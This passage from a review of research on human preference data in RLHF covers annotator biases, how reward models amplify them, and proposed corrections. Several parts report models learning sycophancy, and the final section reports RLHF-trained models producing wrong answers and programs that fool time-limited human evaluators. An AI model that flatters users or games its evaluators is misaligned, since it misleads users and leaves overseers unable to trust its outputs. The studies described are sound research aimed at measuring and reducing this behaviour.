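The effects on the model's behaviour were mixed. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's belief, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both fell further when they used the same reward model with a prompt that asked for truthful answers. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, repeating the user's mistakes became more common, and so did praise for work the user said they liked. The model was already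 sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used an AI grader to decide whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 398 examples, the grader matched human labels about 92% of the time.

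They analysed HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries choose among four answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the winner was more validating than the loser, minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
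|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many comparisons were ties. When the answers differed, the more validating one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

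Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Their conclusion weakens the simple account that annotators teach models to flatter. It fits the Community Alignment data well but the Chatbot Arena data poorly, since the largest Arena figure in the table is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid. That figure could be imprecise, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only about 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

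The differences are also not adjusted for length or general quality, and the two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models. If the better model also happened to be more agreeable, the table would show the same pattern even if voters cared only about quality.

If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will correctly choose answers that agree with them, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they audited the labels without training a model on them. They recommend balancing the data so that it includes enough cases where the user needs correcting.

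### Assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how well overall ratings reflect particular faults. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, mostly written by models, and another rated the texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

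To test the effect of tone, three researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the annotators. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, because the instructions might change how many mistakes a model makes.

Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They judged the cautious answers less accurate than the ordinary ones, but the researchers found them more accurate, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation in a finished dataset because the researchers changed the tone deliberately and checked the errors separately. However, the people who checked the errors had also proposed the hypothesis.

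Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, so a linear fit using one would account for about 46% of the variation in the other. This doesn't establish how much tone affects quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is hard to determine.

"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. At a given quality rating, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models tested. But the models also came from different companies and differed in data and size, so measuring how much assertiveness RLHF adds would require comparing one model before and after that stage.

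### Searching for features automatically

A regression can find only the features that someone thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the features emerge from the answers:

1. A text-embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair.
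3. GPT-5 reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in plain words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the method drops descriptions that don't fit.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects the result, holding the difference in word count fixed.

Across seven datasets, predictions based on these features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as those of a trained reward model. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which used the same kind of autoencoder, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal across six datasets. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) instead asks a language model to propose principles that would explain the labels. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, it found fewer significant preferences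 and missed the unsafe ones described below.

The strongest pattern in the Arena data was a preference against refusals. An answer that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often than one whose competitor refused, or roughly 35% against 65%. Movva and colleagues read examples with high values of this feature and found that the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the other answer often contained unsafe content. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions or roleplay also won less often, by 14 points, and this effect remained when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

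HH-RLHF labels show the opposite preference. Answers that complied with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse than answers that refused. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, and those who do train on contradictory labels.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the Arena labels affect a reward model by training a small one, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on the Arena data. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which random choice would score 25%. When they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again, the safety score rose to 46.2%, and the scores on other subjects stayed within the original margin of error.

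Only the labels changed in this experiment, so it shows causation and not just correlation. A small set of labels can control how a reward model scores refusals, though the team did not train a policy to measure how much the change would affect its behavior.

The same votes also rank models on the Arena leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with corrected labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. The leaderboard therefore partly reflects models' willingness to comply with such requests rather than their quality.

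Annotators also disagree about style. Arena users favored informal language, while PRISM participants disfavored it. Arena and Reddit users also favored jokes, which HH-RLHF annotators disfavored. In Community Alignment, annotators strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that learns only the average preference will treat that minority's disagreement as error.

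Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether annotators reward false answers to those questions, which is a major limitation.

### Testing reward models with altered answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined both the labels and the reward models trained on them, focusing on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite then removed it, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority set the human preference.

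The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time and the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some disagreement is inevitable, since annotators also disagree with one another, but for jargon and vagueness the rate was above 50%.

In 2,500 pairs from the training data, answers with lists won 65.5% of the time against answers without them, and answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn such small imbalances into much stronger preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices.

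The jump from 65.5% to 89.5% is weak evidence for that argument. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. An accurate Bradley-Terry reward model will then score the longer answer 0.24 higher every time, so counting which answer scores higher will give a preference of 100%, even though the model has learned the annotators' preference exactly. Comparing the size of the score gap with the human percentages would avoid this problem. The results for jargon and vagueness are harder to explain this way, because there the reward models and the human majority mostly disagreed.

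Sycophancy produced no such exaggeration in the reward models, which chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. (The AI judges in the study chose it much more often.)

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Conflict over length fell by only 3.4 points, and conflict over lists and sycophancy rose slightly because the training overcorrected the models.

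### When a longer answer contains more

The correlation between length and labels is the best-known pattern in preference data and the hardest to interpret. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite Singhal, Goyal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go* (2024) as a source for it. A longer summary can include more of the original post, so a correction for length like the one Lee and colleagues made may also remove credit for useful content.

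Adding a measure of content to the regression only partly solves the problem. Suppose annotators care about content alone, and that content and length have a correlation *c*. The researcher's measure of content is imperfect, and a fraction *r* of its variation reflects real differences. In a simple linear version of the regression, with content and length on the same scale, length still receives a weight of

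*c*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *c*²*r*)

With *c* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.7, the weight is 0.24, compared with 0.6 if the researcher ignores content. The annotators in this example have no length bias, but length still gets a weight because it helps predict the content that the measure missed. AI models supply most of the feature measurements in this field, so this error is probably common.

Rewriting answers is a better approach if the rewrite makes them longer without adding information. Bharadwaj and colleagues' own example adds information. The short answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A person could reasonably choose the long answer for those details. With 100 questions, a 60.1% preference for longer answers also has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so it is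 barely distinguishable from an even split.

Researchers could separate the effects of length and content by writing four versions of each answer, varying the length (short or long) and the number of facts (few or many). Someone would check the facts independently, as Hosking and colleagues did for errors, and both annotators and reward models would compare the versions. If people chose the padded version over the short one with the same facts, they would have a length bias. If only the reward model scored the padded version higher, the bias would come from what the model had learned from the labels.

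A reward model can learn a misleading rule even from unbiased annotators. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the likely explanation was that sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. The annotators were right to reject those answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices.

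### Public datasets and private ones

Outsiders cannot inspect the labels that large developers train on, and public datasets are a poor guide to them. The effect of a feature often changes direction between public datasets, so knowing its effect in five of them is not enough to determine even its direction in a sixth.

Patterns in preference data depend as much on the answers being compared as on the annotators. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from many models, and these differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment prompted a single model to produce four answers with diverse values, and these differ in the values and advice they contain. Annotators can express preferences only about differences between the answers they see. A developer that collects new labels on its latest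 model's answers will therefore get different patterns from those in HH-RLHF, whose answers date from 2022.

Sharma and colleagues had internal access to the Claude 2 reward model, but its behaviour cannot be traced to the 15,000 public pairs. Those pairs were only part of Anthropic's training data for the model, which combined human labels for helpfulness with AI labels for harmlessness. A developer with the full dataset could run every analysis described here, reverse or reweight the suspect labels, and retrain the model to measure the effect. Outsiders can test the finished model for flattery or verbosity, but they cannot tell from those tests how much of either comes from the labels rather than from pretraining, written demonstrations or the developer's instructions.

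## What the mathematics predicts

The effect of wrong labels on a policy depends more on whether they favour one side than on how many there are. Training weakens the influence of random errors, but it can turn a small bias towards one side into a common behaviour. A simplified mathematical model of RLHF shows why.

### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose a user states a false belief, and annotators compare an answer that agrees with it and an answer that corrects it. Let *p* be the rate at which they would prefer the agreeing answer if they made no mistakes. If a fraction *e* of all labels flip at random, the observed rate is

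p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

The first term on the left counts labels for agreement that stay unchanged, and the second counts labels for correction that flip. With *p* = 40% and *e* = 20%, the observed rate is 44%, so most labels still favour the correction. Random errors move every rate towards 50%, but cannot move it past 50% unless more than half the labels flip.

Now suppose that a fifth of the labels for correction flip and none of the labels for agreement do. Corrections win 60% of accurate labels, so 12% of all labels flip and the observed rate for agreement rises from 40% to 52%. The labels now favor agreement, although fewer of them are wrong than before (12% instead of 20%). Flipping a sixth of the labels for correction, or 10% of all labels, would produce an even split.

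Random errors shrink the margin from 10 points to 6, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1 / 0.6²) to detect it equally well. Collecting more labels does not correct one-sided errors.

Random errors also distort the size of preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one to the other. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the difference shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24 for a 60–40 preference and from 4.6 to 1.3 for a 99–1 preference. A reward model trained on such labels therefore penalises a terrible answer far too little.

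### How training amplifies a lean

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what happens when a developer trains a policy on a reward that favours agreement. The usual objective is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the model before this stage of training. The penalty is 1/*s* times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger *s* makes the penalty smaller and the optimisation stronger.

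The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

trained probability of an answer = base probability × exp(s × reward) / Z

The constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best because the objective equals a constant minus 1/*s* times the KL divergence between the candidate policy and this one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same.

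Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels *Z*. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(*s* × the difference in their rewards). If the reward model has learned the annotators' preferences exactly, the difference is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), and the multiplier is

(p / (1 − p))^s

Suppose that 30% of the base policy's answers agree with a false belief and that annotators prefer agreement to correction 60 to 40. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another. The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At *s* = 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.5, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 39%. At *s* = 5, the factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the share rises to 76%. The table applies the same calculation to the observed rates from the flipped labels.

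| Labels favouring agreement | Share at s = 1, from 30% | Share at s = 5, from 30% | Share at s = 5, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (accurate labels) | 22% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 44% (a fifth of all labels flipped) | 25% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 52% (a fifth of labels for correction flipped) | 32% | 39% | 1.5% |
| 60% (annotators prefer agreement) | 39% | 76% | 7% |

Training still reduces agreement with the false belief when errors are random, though by less than it should. When errors are one-sided, training increases agreement, and stronger optimisation increases it further.

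Two developers could use the same biased labels and get very different policies, because the result depends as much on the starting share as on the labels. A base policy that agrees only 1% of the time reaches 7% at *s* = 5, while the same labels take the other policy to 76%. The first policy would need an *s* of about 11 to pass 50%.

### The covariance theorem

Real answers do not all have one of two scores. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for any behaviour that can be measured in an answer:

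change in the behaviour's average = covariance of the behaviour and exp(s × reward) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers to one prompt. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the answers that show it tend to receive larger weights, where the weight is exp(*s* × reward). For a behaviour that an answer either shows or lacks, the covariance is the share of answers that show it, times the share that lack it, times the difference between the two groups' average weights. In the 60–40 example at *s* = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105. Dividing this by the average weight of all answers, 1.15, gives 0.091, which is the rise from 30% to 39%.

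When optimisation is weak, exp(*s* × reward) is close to 1 + *s* × reward, so the condition simplifies and agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

Stronger optimisation can reverse the effect on agreement, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 4. The average correction scores only 0.4, so weak optimisation increases agreement. Above an *s* of about 0.5, the few high-scoring corrections gain enough weight to push agreement below its starting level. At *s* = 1, the share of agreeing answers is 15%, down from 30% before optimisation. Similarly, a few very persuasive false answers can raise agreement under strong optimisation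 even when corrections score higher on average.

A similar theorem holds for best-of-N selection, but it depends only on the order of the scores. The weight of an answer is the share of base answers that score no higher than it does, raised to the power *N* − 1. If every agreeing answer scores above every correction, best-of-N picks a correction only when all *N* draws are corrections. If 30% of base answers agree, the share among selected answers is 51% with two draws and 83% with five. These shares are the same whether annotators preferred agreement 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, as long as the reward model ranks the answers the same way.

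### Which labels create the lean

A reward model learns how to rank agreeing answers against corrections only from comparisons that pair one with the other. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in each of these mixed pairs, and call the average over all such pairs the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

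The statistic can be negative even when agreeing answers win most mixed comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all mixed comparisons. But the first group scores 0.41 above a correction and the second scores 4.6 below it, so the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.1.

This exception holds only when optimisation is weak. In the example, training lowers agreement only while *s* is below about 0.1, by removing the bad agreeing answers. Stronger training favours the ordinary agreeing answers, which still score above the corrections, and at *s* = 1 the overall share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 37%. The example that Shapira and colleagues use to prove the point has the same structure, so it also reverses as *s* grows.

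Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and then the statistic can mispredict the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers where the statistic is +0.32 and the mean reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a bound on the discrepancy. If all the preference rates for mixed pairs, real and fitted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's average error on those pairs is below about 3.6 percentage points, a steady 60–40 preference for agreement guarantees a positive gap.

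The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. It also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the possibility, raised by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, that a reward model learns to reward agreement from prompts where the user is right and then also rewards it where the user is wrong.

### People who label answers to their own prompts

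Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they do not share the user's belief. They might also share the belief and choose the answer they think is true. Shapira and colleagues point out that if shared belief accounts for much of the bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. They conjecture, but do not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than using independent annotators.

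Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit does not clearly show whether people favour validation more when they judge answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters and Community Alignment participants both wrote their own prompts, but only the Arena voters clearly favoured validation. A direct test would have prompt writers and other people label the same pairs of answers. Using independent annotators would not remove the bias if they shared the prompt writer's misconception, as many would if it were common.

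### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how often the gap is positive, Shapira and colleagues took questions from public tests of factual knowledge and added a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's previous one. A typical suggestion was that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

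Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models. The theory applies to each prompt separately, so a reward model that favours corrections for most misconceptions can still push a policy towards agreeing with the others.

Part of the gap may be due to length and warmth rather than agreement. The two instructions probably produced answers that differed in both, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or the intensity of sentiment. Some prompts are also poorly suited to the test. One of three that they sampled at random to illustrate the scores asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief. The reward models are small public ones, so the 30% to 40%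 figure is no guide to the private models that large developers use.

They next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts a change in behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, then sampled answers from a separate model based on Llama 3 and used the same reward model to select the best of *N*. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts.

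The same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers, which makes this result less surprising. The result still shows that the gap found in answers one model wrote as instructed also appears in ordinary answers from another model. The researchers did not measure human preferences on these prompts, so the result does not test the earlier step in the argument, from human labels to the reward.

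They also found that a Llama model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. That comparison covers only one pair of models and does not show that the reward gap caused the difference.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing answer. The right amount is

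(1/s) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

or zero if that is negative. In the 60–40 example, it is 0.41 at every value of *s*, which exactly cancels the annotators' preference and holds the share of agreeing answers at 30%. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one this produces is the closest to the policy that ordinary training would have given. The correction only prevents an increase, so a base policy that is already sycophantic stays that way.

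A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. The simpler version uses one penalty for all prompts. It keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Both versions require a reliable way to detect agreement and a way to identify prompts that contain a false belief. The second is harder. Applying the penalty to every prompt would also discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. Agreement can also be hard to detect when an answer endorses a belief through selective framing, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

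Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That result supports using a penalty in general, but not the claim that Shapira and colleagues' penalty preserves more of the benefits of training.

Shapira and colleagues also think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with rules or AI oversight, which would avoid inheriting annotators' biases. But the formulas apply whoever supplies the labels. An AI judge that prefers agreement 60 to 40 would have the same effect as the human annotators, and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the AI judges chose flattering answers much more often than people did.

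### What happens to disagreement

So far, *p* has been a single rate for all annotators. If 60% of annotators always prefer one answer and 40% always prefer the other, the labels split the same way as they would if every annotator preferred the first answer 60% of the time. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases because its input does not identify who supplied each label.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes the annotator's identity, their criterion, and passing influences on their judgement. They prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers.

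The proof relies on the fact that, at the optimum, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had, leaving aside a small technical term. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

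Borda count also explains why random errors do so little harm. Flipping a fraction *e* of the labels turns every win rate *p* into *p*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*. The average win rates change in the same way, so the answers keep their order. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context adds noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the learned order matches the order of the answers' average value to annotators.

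When hidden context affects some answers more than others, the two orders can differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college, trained on feedback from mostly high-income users, most of whom would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but each label records only which answer a user preferred, not how much it mattered to them. So 80% of the labels go against the information, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

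Better statistics cannot solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always determine from comparisons alone how options rank by average value, even with unlimited data. They also note that it is sometimes desirable to give extreme preferences little weight, because a system that followed the most intense preferences could be dangerous.

DPO has the same problem. It replaces the separate reward model with an implicit one but still combines all annotators' labels into a single score (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

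### Why annotators might misreport

Under Borda count, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. With three options, the rule usually gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so A wins.

Now suppose the two annotators who favour B label as if their ranking were B, C, A. All five annotators actually rank C last, so these two lie only when they compare A with C. A drops to 6 points, B still has 7, and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five annotators prefer A to B and the labels for that pair have not changed.

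Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory, where it is well known, but it does not carry over directly to preference labels when a prompt has only two answers. Borda count is then an ordinary majority vote, and an annotator cannot lower a rival answer's score by ranking a third answer above it. Many preference datasets have just one pair per prompt, so this manipulation would have to work indirectly, through what the reward model generalises from similar answers to other prompts.

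The annotators also need a reason to care about the finished policy and some idea of how others will label. Paid workers labelling for an unnamed client probably have neither. Users of a public feedback system are more likely to have both, particularly if they organise around a political or commercial aim.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over scores instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The predicted probability that answer A beats answer B is then

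Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads the probability over a fixed set of scores. Both learn from ordinary preference labels, and neither needs to know who the annotators were. If people disagree about an answer because of something the model cannot see, the answer should get a wide distribution.

The first test of the method used a made-up problem with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Option 0.9 was therefore worth 0.9 on average but won only about 50% of comparisons, while option 0.79 won about 89%. An ordinary reward model ranked the options by Borda count, as the theorem predicts, and the distributional model gave wide distributions to the options whose value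 was uncertain.

They then used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets has no information about which criterion applied to which pair. To test the consequences, the researchers took jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help), each with a safe answer and a harmful one. They counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

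| Reward model and training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, both, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, both, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

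The cautious score is the bottom 1% point of an answer's distribution, so it penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by another. The best distributional model had an error rate of 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model, but it was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The cautious score accounts for the whole improvement, since with the mean score the distributional models chose the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. The researchers compared scores for existing answers and did not train a policy, so the results do not establish how a chatbot trained this way would behave.

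The method also detected that the data contained two criteria. The bell-curve model attributed 89% of the variation in value to the answers themselves in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could treat a low figure as a warning, but could not tell from it whether the cause was mixed instructions, differing values or careless work.

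Scoring responses cautiously is sensible for jailbreaks, but it would make the Pell Grant problem worse. Information that a minority badly needs and the majority dislikes would get a wide distribution of scores, and a cautious score would push it down further. The developer still has to decide what the disagreement means before choosing how to respond to it.

### Rules that reward honest labelling

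Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether a training method can remove annotators' incentive to lie. In their model, each annotator has a personal reward function and wants the final policy to score well on it. Annotators can label according to their true function or pretend to have a different one. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a better result on average by pretending than by labelling honestly, whatever the other annotators report.

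They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences lack this property. With one of them, a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, make the policy almost as bad as possible by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Without further assumptions, however, every strategyproof method with *k* annotators has cases where the policy achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. With five annotators, that limit is 20%, and more data does not raise it.

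The argument uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one annotator works badly when all the others want the opposite, as does choosing between two fixed answers when both are nearly worthless. These are worst cases, and a strategyproof method could do much better when annotators mostly agree.

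Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding assumptions and accepting a small remaining incentive to lie. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's reward function separately, as a list of weights on known features of the answers.
2. Draw a region of uncertainty around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, allowing for every combination of values within those regions.
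4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

Using the median discourages exaggeration. Suppose five annotators give brevity weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean and the median are both 1. If the last annotator claims a weight of 30, the mean rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1.

With *d* features and *n* labels from each annotator, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). It also depends on how well that annotator's comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies, since a lie could steer training towards any of them. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for coverage, the policy falls short of the best one by at most about

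√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term falls as the number of annotators grows, but the second rises. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of annotators, a developer needs four times as many labels from each, so eight times as many in total. A project with 10 annotators and 10,000 labels that expanded to 20 annotators would need 80,000 labels, costing $80,000 at Lambert's lower price.

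The method assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of features the developer already knows, but the reward models used for language models are neural networks. It also assumes that the developer can adjust the average level of each feature independently, which is unrealistic for features such as length and detail that tend to rise together. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more general rewards and restricted sets of policies to future work. They support the method with proofs rather than by training a language model.

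The guarantee that the policy approaches the best average result also relies on the median being close to the mean, which it may not be when preferences are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users have a weight of −1 on the information and 20% have a weight of 10. The mean is 1.2 but the median is −1, and adding more users in the same proportions does not bring them closer. Using the median protects the policy from people who exaggerate, but it also gives no extra weight to strong preferences that are sincere.

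## Training experiments in which the labels are honest

The mathematical results assume perfect training on unlimited data. To see what happens in practice, researchers train a model and compare its behaviour before and after training. In the experiments described here, the labels reflect the actual judgements of the annotators, or of the AI models that stand in for them, yet the policy still learns behaviour that the developer did not want.

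### What annotators cannot see

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

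Evaluators then judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 readers had three minutes per question. The 10 programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the reading policy twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on judgements from people who evaluated arguments about similar questions without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule approximated how their evaluators checked programs, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. Its verdicts correlated with the evaluators'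 at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs judged correct | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

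The models' real accuracy barely changed in any of the three runs. After training with the task-specific reward, the readers' judgments were less accurate than random guessing.

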